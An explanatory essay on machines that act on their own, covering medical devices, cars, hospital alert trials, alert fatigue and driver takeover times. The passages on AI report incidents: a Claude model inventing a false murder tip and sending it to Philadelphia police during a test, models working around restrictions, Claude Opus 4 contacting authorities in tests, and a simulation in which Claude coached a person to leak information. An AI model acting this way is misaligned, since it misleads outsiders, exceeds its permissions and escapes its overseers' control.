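An implanted defibrillator can mistake a fast but harmless rhythm, or electrical noise from a broken wire, for a dangerous rhythm and give a painful shock to someone who is fully awake. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) tested how readily the device should act in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, a trial with 1,500 patients. The defibrillators began treatment at 170 beats per minute in one group, a conventional setting, and at 200 in another. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of the first group received treatment they didn't need, compared with 4% of the second. Deaths were also lower in the second group, at 3.2% compared with 6.6%. The trial couldn't show exactly why, but it is good evidence that a machine can act too readily even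 when the danger is real and fast.

Automated insulin delivery acts more gently and much more often. In a typical system, a sensor sends a glucose reading to an insulin pump every five minutes, and software predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead. The pump reduces or stops the insulin if the predicted level is too low, and gives more, within limits, if it is too high. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) compared such a system with an ordinary pump and sensor in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Over six months, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

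The wearer still has to do some tasks, such as entering meals into the pump. These systems also can't remove insulin that is already in the body, and most of them can't raise blood sugar directly. When a severe low is coming, the pump can stop delivering insulin, but the wearer still has to eat or drink sugar. The device therefore still needs an alert, and a sleeping wearer may miss it, though this is a smaller problem than it would be without automation.

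A watch that detects falls can call for help but can't treat the wearer. After a hard fall, an Apple Watch taps the wrist, sounds an alarm and lets the wearer call for help or dismiss the alert. It calls automatically only if the wearer has been still for about a minute. It first counts down for 30 seconds, then calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message and gives the wearer's location.

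Cars do something similar for drivers who stop responding. Level 3 cars can perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, and some Level 2 cars can also stop themselves. If the driver stops steering or using the pedals, Volkswagen's Emergency Assist sounds warnings and then jolts the brakes. If the driver still does nothing, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane. The driver can take back control at any point by steering, braking or accelerating. A car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, but a moving car with an unconscious driver is more dangerous.

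### Why people accept them

Each of these devices responds to a narrow trigger, such as a heart rate or a fall followed by stillness, and can take only a few actions. Engineers can test those actions thousands of times before anyone depends on them. A defibrillator can shock at the wrong moment, but it can't take an action it wasn't built for, such as emailing the patient's employer.

When there is time, the person can cancel the action. A wearable defibrillator, a vest for patients who may need protection for only a few months, sounds an alarm before a shock, and a conscious patient can hold down two buttons to prevent it. A patient who faints lets go, so the buttons also test whether the shock is needed. An implanted defibrillator doesn't give the patient this choice, although a clinician can usually suspend its shocks by holding a magnet over it. The implanted device must instead rely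 on its second check of the heart rhythm to prevent an unneeded shock, which is one reason to set its threshold carefully.

Consent also matters. The patient agreed to the defibrillator, and a doctor chose its settings. Consent is weaker for the watch because Apple turns fall detection on automatically for users whose profile gives their age as 55 or over, though the wearer can switch it off. In all these cases, the machine acts to help the person it monitors.

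The emergency dispatcher agreed to much less than the device's user did. In the winter of 2022–23, dispatchers in American ski areas received large numbers of automatic calls because Apple's crash detection had mistaken skiers' falls for car accidents. Each skier could cancel the call, but people in thick jackets didn't notice the countdown. The false alarms caused the skiers very little trouble, but they took up dispatchers' time that somebody with a real emergency might have needed.

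The European Union prepared better for automatic calls from cars. New car models there must call the emergency number when a crash sets off the airbags, and EU law required call centres to be ready for these calls several months before cars had to make them. The call also opens a voice line, so the dispatcher can ask the people in the car what happened.

Other people still have responsibilities when a machine acts by itself. Doctors commonly tell patients with an implanted defibrillator to phone the clinic after a single shock if they feel well, and to call an ambulance after several. The device has taken the step that couldn't wait, but the patient and the clinic still have to find out why the shock happened.

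### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A general AI model with web access can fill in any form it finds and write anything in it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. One page was about a real killing and had a form for tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

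Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company says these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found that the tip had been marked as spam in the website's records and had never reached a detective.

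In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, Anthropic described this and other cases, some involving government websites, and said that they had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The police, however, called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and, in a statement that appears in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

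This was an unintended action, not a designed alert. The model was making up a task to complete and hadn't detected a danger, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a real threat. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That explanation doesn't seem to fit this case, because the form was open and the instructions allowed the action, so the model had no restriction to work around.

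But the incident does show which safeguards are missing when a general model can contact outsiders. A defibrillator's designers can list everything it might do, but nobody at Anthropic had listed sending a tip to the police. There was also no countdown during which a person could have stopped the tip. The police weren't prepared to receive it either. It went to spam, for reasons they haven't explained. That was lucky here, but a true warning sent through the same form might have ended up there too.

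### What AI companies tell their models

The idea of an AI model deliberately reporting people became controversial in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In tests, researchers had given the model access to tools and email, placed it in invented scenarios of serious wrongdoing and told it to act boldly. It sometimes contacted the authorities or the press. Anthropic presented this as a risk and, according to the technology site BGR, warned that the model could get things wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

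Many developers were furious anyway. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quotes one founder who wrote, "i will never give this model access to my computer". Even if he overstated how likely a report was, he had a point, because people who expect software to inform on them will hide things from it, including things it could help with.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once the model has exhausted other options. But for now it tells Claude to basically rule out doing so without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that the model's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object or refuse to help. If someone's life is at risk, it should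 point the user to emergency services.

OpenAI takes much the same position in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions say the assistant should not make itself an enforcer of laws or morality. If someone may be in imminent danger, it should give safety advice and encourage the user to get help. It generally shouldn't respond to suspected bad intent by taking outside action, such as making a phone call, because OpenAI thinks this could do more harm than good without much more context.

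The lack of context is a serious problem. A model often can't check whether a document is genuine or whether a threat comes from a novel, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can go and examine the patient. Someone could also plant false evidence to get an enemy reported. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a model reads 10 million conversations a day, 10 of which contain a real plan to kill. If it catches all 10 but wrongly reports one innocent conversation in 10,000, the police would receive about 1,000 false reports a day along with the 10 real ones.

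A defender of autonomous action can object that these rules will sometimes keep a model from alerting anyone when it alone has the information that someone is about to die. That will probably happen. It is less of a problem at companies where software passes alarming conversations to staff, who can then decide to call the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic's staff did so. The problem is greater when someone runs a model on their own computer, because there may be no staff to tell.

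The guidelines could also permit something like the watch. If a user tells a voice assistant about crushing chest pain and then stops answering, the assistant could announce that it will call an ambulance in 30 seconds and then do so, provided the user had switched on this feature earlier. The trigger is fairly narrow, the call is the only action, and anyone who can speak can cancel it. A false alarm would waste an ambulance crew's time, but designers can measure and reduce that waste.

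Reporting a user to the police is different because it accuses the person whom the system monitors. That person may never have agreed to it, and a countdown would be little help, since a dangerous user would simply press cancel. A false report can put armed officers at an innocent person's door. The case for autonomous action is therefore strong for rescue and weak for accusation, at least while models can't check what they are told. (Choosing among the milder steps between silence and a phone call is a separate problem.)

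### The responsibility gap

If a machine acts alone and harms someone, it may be hard to say who is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. If an operator follows the manual and the machine still hurts someone, the manufacturer is to blame. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can change the rules it acts on. The manufacturer can then no longer predict what it will do, and the operator may be unable to inspect or correct it in time, so neither has the knowledge and control that blame requires.

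The machine can't be held responsible instead, because it has no money to pay a victim and it's hard to see what punishing it would mean. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they do.

An ordinary defibrillator doesn't raise this problem, since it follows settings a doctor chose. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closer to raising it. The model doesn't keep learning while it works, but its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and nobody told it to contact the police. Quite plausibly, no engineer at Anthropic had ever imagined a false murder tip.

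The usual reply is that whoever authorised the machine to act remains answerable for what it does. Anthropic chose to run the model on live websites, selected pages at random and left form submissions open. On this view, Anthropic is answerable even if it didn't foresee this particular tip, because it could easily have foreseen that a model inventing tasks on random pages would eventually send something false to someone who took it seriously.

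Negligence law has long reasoned this way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have foreseen, and was badly burned. The House of Lords still allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of injury. Matthias's argument is much weaker if responsibility requires only that people foresee the kind of harm.

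The philosopher Sven Nyholm made a related reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argues that a self-driving car doesn't act independently in the sense that would leave a gap in responsibility. People set its goals, monitor its performance and can update or stop it, so he thinks it is better compared to a subordinate whose superiors remain in charge.

There will still be harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The law can compensate victims even then through strict liability, much as it makes the keeper of a tiger pay for an attack. Nobody would be to blame, which may leave a victim's family with no one to be angry at, but that is better than blaming someone who wasn't at fault. Elish's work on moral crumple zones suggests that the blame would probably fall on someone like a nurse who happened to be on shift when the software called the wrong ambulance, even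 if the nurse hadn't authorised anything.

A harder case is an AI that acts through a person. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude, without being told to, coached someone into leaking information about a dangerous AI model. Lynch, a researcher quoted in the article, pointed out that much of the motivation for the leak came from the AI, and doubted that the decision was entirely the leaker's own. Another person quoted there was sceptical and said that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. That is a fair objection to treating the simulation as a forecast, but it doesn't settle whether a decision made this way is the person's own. The same question would arise if a hospital's AI talked a nurse into calling the police about a patient. The nurse would be responsible for checking the claim, and whoever let the software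 make accusations would be responsible for allowing it.

Authorisation can also be unclear when several organisations are involved. In Philadelphia, one company had built the model, chosen the test and written the instructions. Suppose instead that a hospital buys software that alerts nurses, and an update lets it call ambulances too. If the vendor enabled this without asking, the vendor should be responsible for the first needless call. If the hospital switched it on after reading the false-alarm rate, the hospital is mostly responsible, though the vendor is still responsible for the accuracy of that rate.

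## Do patients do better when someone must answer their alerts?

All five views assume that a prompt response to an alert helps the monitored person. Large trials have given this assumption less support than one might expect. In two of the trials below, staff had to follow up tens of thousands of alerts, and their patients were about as likely to return to hospital as unmonitored patients.

A result like that has two possible explanations. The *detector*, meaning the sensor and the software that decides when to alert, may flag the wrong patients or flag them too late. Or the detector may work well enough, but nobody reads the alert in time, or the person who reads it can't change the treatment. Who is to blame depends partly on which explanation is right, because a nurse who responds faster can't make up for a detector that flags the wrong patients.

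The most trustworthy evidence comes from randomised trials, which use chance to decide which patients get the monitoring. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the monitoring.

### Three trials of heart failure monitoring

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Fluid builds up in the lungs and legs, so sudden weight gain is a warning sign. A doctor alerted to it can raise the dose of a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more fluid, and may keep the patient out of hospital. The doctor often has days to do this, so if alerts help patients with any condition, they should help patients with heart failure.

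Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010) reported the Tele-HF trial, run at 33 American cardiology practices, in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*. Patients phoned an automated system every day and used the keypad to answer questions about their symptoms and weight. Certain answers raised an alert. A coordinator at the practice read the results every weekday except holidays, and the practice had to contact the patient and record what it had done. If it recorded nothing, staff at Yale University followed up with the practice. The system raised 29,163 alerts, a median of 21 per patient.

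Ong, Romano and colleagues designed the next trial, BEAT-HF, partly to fix the weaknesses of Tele-HF, and reported it in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (2016). Patients from six Californian medical centres got wireless scales and blood pressure monitors, and nurses at a call centre checked the readings daily and coached the patients by phone. *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions* (Black, Romano and colleagues, 2014) lists the readings that counted as urgent, such as a heart rate below 40 or above 110 in someone without symptoms. When a reading crossed a threshold, a nurse phoned the patient to find out why. If the answer was worrying, the nurse notified the patient's doctor or told the patient to go to an emergency department. About one reading in 12, or 18,531 in all, crossed a threshold.

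*Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) tested a much more intensive programme in Germany. Patients sent their readings to a centre at the Charité hospital in Berlin, where a doctor was available day and night. The centre's doctors could change a patient's drugs, ask a local doctor to examine the patient, or arrange hospital admission. If a patient's data didn't arrive, the centre made contact within 24 hours.

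In the results below, the monitored group comes first and the usual-care group second.

| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,653 | 1,437 | 1,538 |
| Daily data | Symptoms and weight | Weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms | Weight, blood pressure, ECG, blood oxygen and self-rated health |
| Who read the data | Practice coordinators, on weekdays | Call-centre nurses, daily | Doctors and nurses, around the clock |
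| How well patients kept it up | By week 26, 55% of those who had ever called were calling at least three times a week | Patients sent data on 52% of days | 97% of patients sent data on at least 70% of days |
| Main result | Readmission or death within 180 days: 52.3% and 51.5% | Readmission within 180 days: 50.8% and 49.2% | Days lost per year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays: 17.8 and 24.2 |
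| Deaths | 11.1% and 11.4% in 180 days | 14.0% and 15.8% in 180 days | 8.0% and 11.5% in about a year |

Tele-HF and BEAT-HF found no benefit in their main outcomes. In BEAT-HF, fewer monitored patients died in the first 30 days, but this was one of several secondary results, and by six months chance could easily explain the difference in deaths.

TIM-HF2 did find a benefit. Koehler and colleagues calculate that five patients using the programme for a year would together gain about a month alive and out of hospital. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because the main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). A second analysis, which followed deaths to day 393 even among patients who had left the trial early, found a slightly smaller benefit that narrowly missed statistical significance.

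### Was it the round-the-clock centre?

Koehler and colleagues think the key was having doctors and nurses who were always available and could act promptly. Their record of the centre's work supports this. The staff received about a million measurements, made 3,546 changes to patients' drugs (nearly five per patient on average) and arranged 57 unplanned cardiovascular admissions. A sophisticated detector is unlikely to explain the result, because the software ranked patients for review using what *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation* describes as a conventional algorithm based on heuristic rules.

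But the trials differed in many other ways. Patients in TIM-HF2 had left hospital about three months earlier on average, while Tele-HF recruited people who had been in hospital within the past 30 days and BEAT-HF enrolled them before they went home. Most BEAT-HF patients were in the two most severe of the four standard heart failure classes, compared with just under half in TIM-HF2. Koehler and colleagues excluded people with major depression because their earlier research suggested that the programme would not help them. Patients in TIM-HF2 also sent their data far more reliably, and staff can't respond to readings they never receive.

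Drug treatment differed too. According to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*, only 19% of BEAT-HF patients took an aldosterone antagonist, an important type of heart failure drug. More than half of TIM-HF2 patients did. BEAT-HF patients should therefore have had more room to improve, if the alerts had led doctors to prescribe more.

The choice of outcome may also have favoured TIM-HF2. If an alert sends a patient to hospital for two days and prevents a two-week stay, the short stay counts as a failure when the outcome is readmissions but as a success when it is days in hospital. In TIM-HF2, 35% of monitored patients died or had an unplanned cardiovascular admission, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

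The main reason to doubt that constant staffing made the difference is an earlier trial by the same German group. TIM-HF followed 710 patients and also had a centre that was open 24 hours a day, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, yet it did not reduce deaths. The researchers looked through its results for the kinds of patient who seemed to benefit, then recruited new patients of those kinds for TIM-HF2. Testing the idea on new patients was the right approach, but the choice of patients may have mattered as much as the centre.

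*Telemonitoring With Case Management for Seniors With Heart Failure* (2011) separated the effect of the detector from that of the response more directly, by keeping the response the same and adding a detector. In this randomised trial of older Americans, nurses managed the care of both groups, and one group also had internet-connected monitoring. The monitoring made no discernible difference to illness or deaths. This suggests that a detector may add little when a nurse is already in regular contact, though these nurses had less power to change treatment than the doctors in Berlin.

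Reviews that pool many trials disagree about how much the type of programme matters. *Digital Health Strategies in Heart Failure*, which covers 16 trials with 8,618 patients, found that structured remote management cut deaths by about 21%. Monitoring alone cut them by about 7%, which could be chance. The review concludes that the benefit depends partly on how intensively clinicians can respond to the monitoring. But a statistically significant result for one type of programme and not the other doesn't show that their effects differ.

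Ferreira and Muller (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring in Heart Failure*, compared telephone support, home devices and implanted sensors across 65 trials. They found about 9% fewer deaths with monitoring overall and no significant difference between the three types. These categories describe the technology more than the response, so a weekday coordinator and a 24-hour medical team can be in the same group. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* compared the features of 32 trials and found none that clearly predicted success.

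The trials make it plausible that patients benefit when the people who read their alerts can change their treatment, but they don't prove it. They give much stronger evidence that a duty to phone the patient is not enough, because Tele-HF and BEAT-HF both imposed that duty.

It may also be hard to copy the German programme. Four doctors and five nurses worked full time at the centre during the day, and two doctors covered each night, one of them from home. The 765 monitored patients joined over nearly four years and took part for about a year each, so the centre looked after only about 160 at a time on average. That is many times the staffing per patient that the 2023 consensus statement recommends for heart device clinics. NIHR Evidence's *telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a British commentary on the trial, describes the results as persuasive but such a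 programme as likely to be expensive.

### Warnings on the hospital ward

A hospital usually has somebody qualified nearby to answer an alert, but a poor detector will still miss patients who need help. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model sold by Epic, whose record software is in many American hospitals. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right. Even a nurse who answered every alert within a minute would have had no warning from the model in two-thirds of the cases. The study measured the model's accuracy and not its effect on patients.

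Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis alert system called TREWS in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. TREWS monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals and prompted a doctor or another senior clinician to evaluate each alert. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

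Because TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, it bears directly on whether a fast answer saves lives, but nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow answer. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when the patient had textbook symptoms and was easier to treat, or when the ward had enough staff, which would also help patients in other ways. If clinicians instead rushed to the patients who looked closest to death, the comparison could understate the benefit of a fast answer. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that appear in the records, but the records often don't show that the ward was busy or that a patient's symptoms were puzzling.

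The same problem arises when researchers compare patients who use a monitor faithfully with those who don't. *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death* makes this comparison using data from BEAT-HF. Patients were randomly assigned to receive scales, but whether they used them each morning was not random. A patient too ill to stand sends no weight, so missing data can be associated with death even if the monitoring has no effect.

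Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, used software to estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. The alerts went to nurses working remotely, who reviewed the patient's record and, if the alert seemed justified, phoned a rapid response nurse at the hospital. Ward staff therefore didn't have to deal with alerts that no one had checked. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) evaluated the programme in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* as it spread to 19 hospitals. They compared hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, 15,487 after the programme had started at that hospital and 28,462 before. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme.

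This comparison is more convincing than the one for TREWS because it includes patients whose alerts got a slow answer or none. However, the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, and other care may have improved over the same period. Kaiser also introduced the software, the remote nurses and the ward procedures together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), a smaller British study, describes a system that also sent alerts beyond the bedside, relaying abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) before the system began to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%) afterwards. A before-and-after study is weak evidence because the two groups of patients may have differed, but staff did give more fluids and antibiotics in response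 to the alerts, which is how one would expect such a system to work.

### When an alert does harm

Studies of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show how misleading the weaker study designs can be. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten non-randomised studies of these alerts, seven of which reported better results for patients. None of the three randomised trials it lists had results as favourable.

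In the first large trial, the software notified a clinician and a pharmacist about 1,201 patients and sent no alerts about another 1,192. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the alerts changed neither the patients' treatment nor their outcomes. That might mean clinicians ignored the alerts.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a larger trial, randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. When a clinician opened the record of a patient in the alert group, a message about the kidney injury appeared. Overall, about 21% of patients in each group got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days. Worryingly, at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts.

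This result comes from only two hospitals, and trials that examine many subgroups sometimes find alarming differences by chance. Still, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* reports that the trial's researchers thought the harm was real. One explanation they suggested is that clinicians responded to the alerts by giving unnecessary intravenous fluid, which can overload a patient whose kidneys are failing.

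No drug reverses most kidney injuries, so good care mostly means finding the cause, stopping drugs that damage the kidneys and managing fluids carefully. An alert that only names the condition doesn't help much with any of this. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* argues that alerts may be inefficient on their own, and found fewer deaths after a Brazilian hospital combined them with a set of recommended steps. This study was also non-randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the trials.

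### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Sepsis has an effective treatment that doctors can start at once, and the newer evidence on sepsis alerts is better. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues randomised the order in which 45 wards in Saudi Arabia began showing staff sepsis alerts. The software ran on every ward from the beginning, but staff could not see its alerts until their ward's turn came. The trial therefore tested the effect of showing staff the alerts.

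One study of sepsis alerts on hospital wards included about 60,000 patients. The software used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Patients on wards where staff could see the alerts had a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days, after adjustment. Staff who could see an alert were more likely to test the patient's blood for lactate, a sign of sepsis, and to order fluids. Although more patients on these wards started dialysis, the study is some of the best evidence that telling ward staff about a danger can save lives.

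*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) tested CONCERN, software that looks for signs in the records that nurses are worried, such as extra checks of vital signs or comments written at odd hours. It shows the care team a coloured risk level. The trial randomised 74 hospital units and covered about 61,000 hospital stays. Patients on units with CONCERN had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time and were 25% more likely to have an unexpected transfer to intensive care, which suggests that staff acted on the warning. The fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a coloured marker, so it would be wise to wait for another trial before relying on its size. If the result holds up, the software may have helped mainly by alerting doctors to concerns that nurses already had.

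Epic has also replaced its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Version 2 did better than the first version on every measure at every site. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

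Those percentages count each hospital visit once, but staff receive individual alerts. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

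According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Other current models have similar trouble with false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of 31,951 hospital stays published in June 2026, found six false alerts for every true one. As with heart monitors, part of the reason is that the condition is rare. Sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of those stays.

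### Alert fatigue

People who receive many alerts that don't matter start to ignore or dismiss them, a problem called *alert fatigue*. Researchers have measured it most often with the warnings doctors see when prescribing drugs. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

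Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about half of medication alerts, and that about half of the overrides they examined were appropriate. For example, a doctor may already know about a drug interaction and be watching for it. The danger is that dismissing alerts becomes a habit and doctors dismiss important ones too.

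Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also reduced acceptance.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms from patients' monitors needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more of these in the previous two hours. The study was not randomised, so the nurses may simply have been busier at those times. But when only one alarm in 100 needs action, a nurse has a good reason to finish feeding a baby before checking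 the next one.

Fatigue is not inevitable, however. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. They may have kept answering because more than a third of the alerts they checked seemed right to them. A hospital with a much lower response rate should probably examine its alerts before blaming its staff.

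### Following a machine that is wrong

The opposite mistake is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) showed this by asking 30 junior doctors to interpret ECGs (heart recordings) with and without a computer's reading. The computer helped overall. But when its reading was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time when they had seen it and 35% when they had not.

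Explanations may do little to protect people from an AI's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed patients in written cases correctly 73% of the time without help. When the researchers gave them predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. The clinicians had no patient to examine, so the effect might be weaker at a real bedside.

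This weakens the idea that a human check makes an alert safe. The check is most useful when the software is wrong, and that is also when the software is most likely to mislead the person checking. Kaiser's remote nurses could also be misled, but the rapid response nurse then examined the patient. A second opinion helps more if it uses information the software didn't have.

### Blaming the nurse who dismissed the alert

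Suppose Ms. Dee, the nurse in Mello's example, works with a sepsis model that produces 30 alerts for every case that begins within 12 hours. If each alert takes five minutes to check properly, she needs two and a half hours to find one patient, on top of her other work. She starts to dismiss alerts after a glance at the screen, and she is nearly always right. One night she dismisses an alert for a patient who has sepsis and dies.

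An investigator would judge Dee more fairly by asking how many alerts she had that night, how many of the earlier ones were false, and whether she had time to check them all. Viewed alone, that alert will look like a clear warning that she ignored. If any nurse on that shift would probably have missed some alerts, blaming Dee mostly punishes her for being on duty when the missed alert turned out to matter.

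The investigator should also ask why the response depended on Dee alone. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* traces many missed deteriorations to systems that rely on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. High-reliability industries add backups so that one failure doesn't cause the whole system to fail. The hospital could have sent unanswered alerts to a second nurse, as a good on-call agreement would require. It chose not to, and Dee couldn't have changed that during her shift.

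It's also hard to know whether a faster answer would have saved the patient. A trial's average result doesn't show what would have happened to one person, since an alert that makes no difference to most people may still save a few. But after Tele-HF and the kidney trials, we can't assume that answering an alert would have prevented the harm. That assumption is safer for sepsis, because fewer patients died in the Saudi trial when staff could see the alerts, though most would have had the same outcome either way.

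None of this excuses every recipient. If a technician gets two alerts in a night, each with a clear recording of ventricular tachycardia, and leaves both unread to watch television, alert fatigue is not the cause. The technician has the time and information to act, and the danger is obvious. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert without looking at a patient who is confused and struggling to breathe is also at fault, because those symptoms are a warning even without the alert.

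Hospitals can find out which kind of case they have before anyone dies, because the software usually records who dismissed each alert and how quickly. A hospital that followed up unanswered alerts, as Yale's staff did in Tele-HF, might discover that one nurse ignores alerts that everyone else answers, and would then have reason to speak to that nurse. If the hospital finds that the whole ward dismisses nine out of ten alerts and changes nothing, it is in much the same position as Tesla was with McGee's 23 strikeouts.

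## Can drivers take back control when the car asks?

A Level 3 driver has to take over when the car asks, and in experiments most people manage this within a few seconds. A Level 2 driver has to supervise the whole time and may get no warning when the system makes a mistake. This is probably harder than the Level 3 task despite looking easier, for the same reason that Uber's test driver in Tempe had a difficult job.

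### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the car's request, or from the moment a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

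The slowest average takeover came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time tend to use it, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a slow takeover can mean the driver is being careful. Earlier analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that each extra second of warning lengthened the takeover by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

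Response time also depends on what the driver was doing. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds, while looking at something hands-free added only 0.29. This supports Britain's decision to let users-in-charge watch the car's own screen but not use a phone. A few studies found that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Age had no consistent effect.

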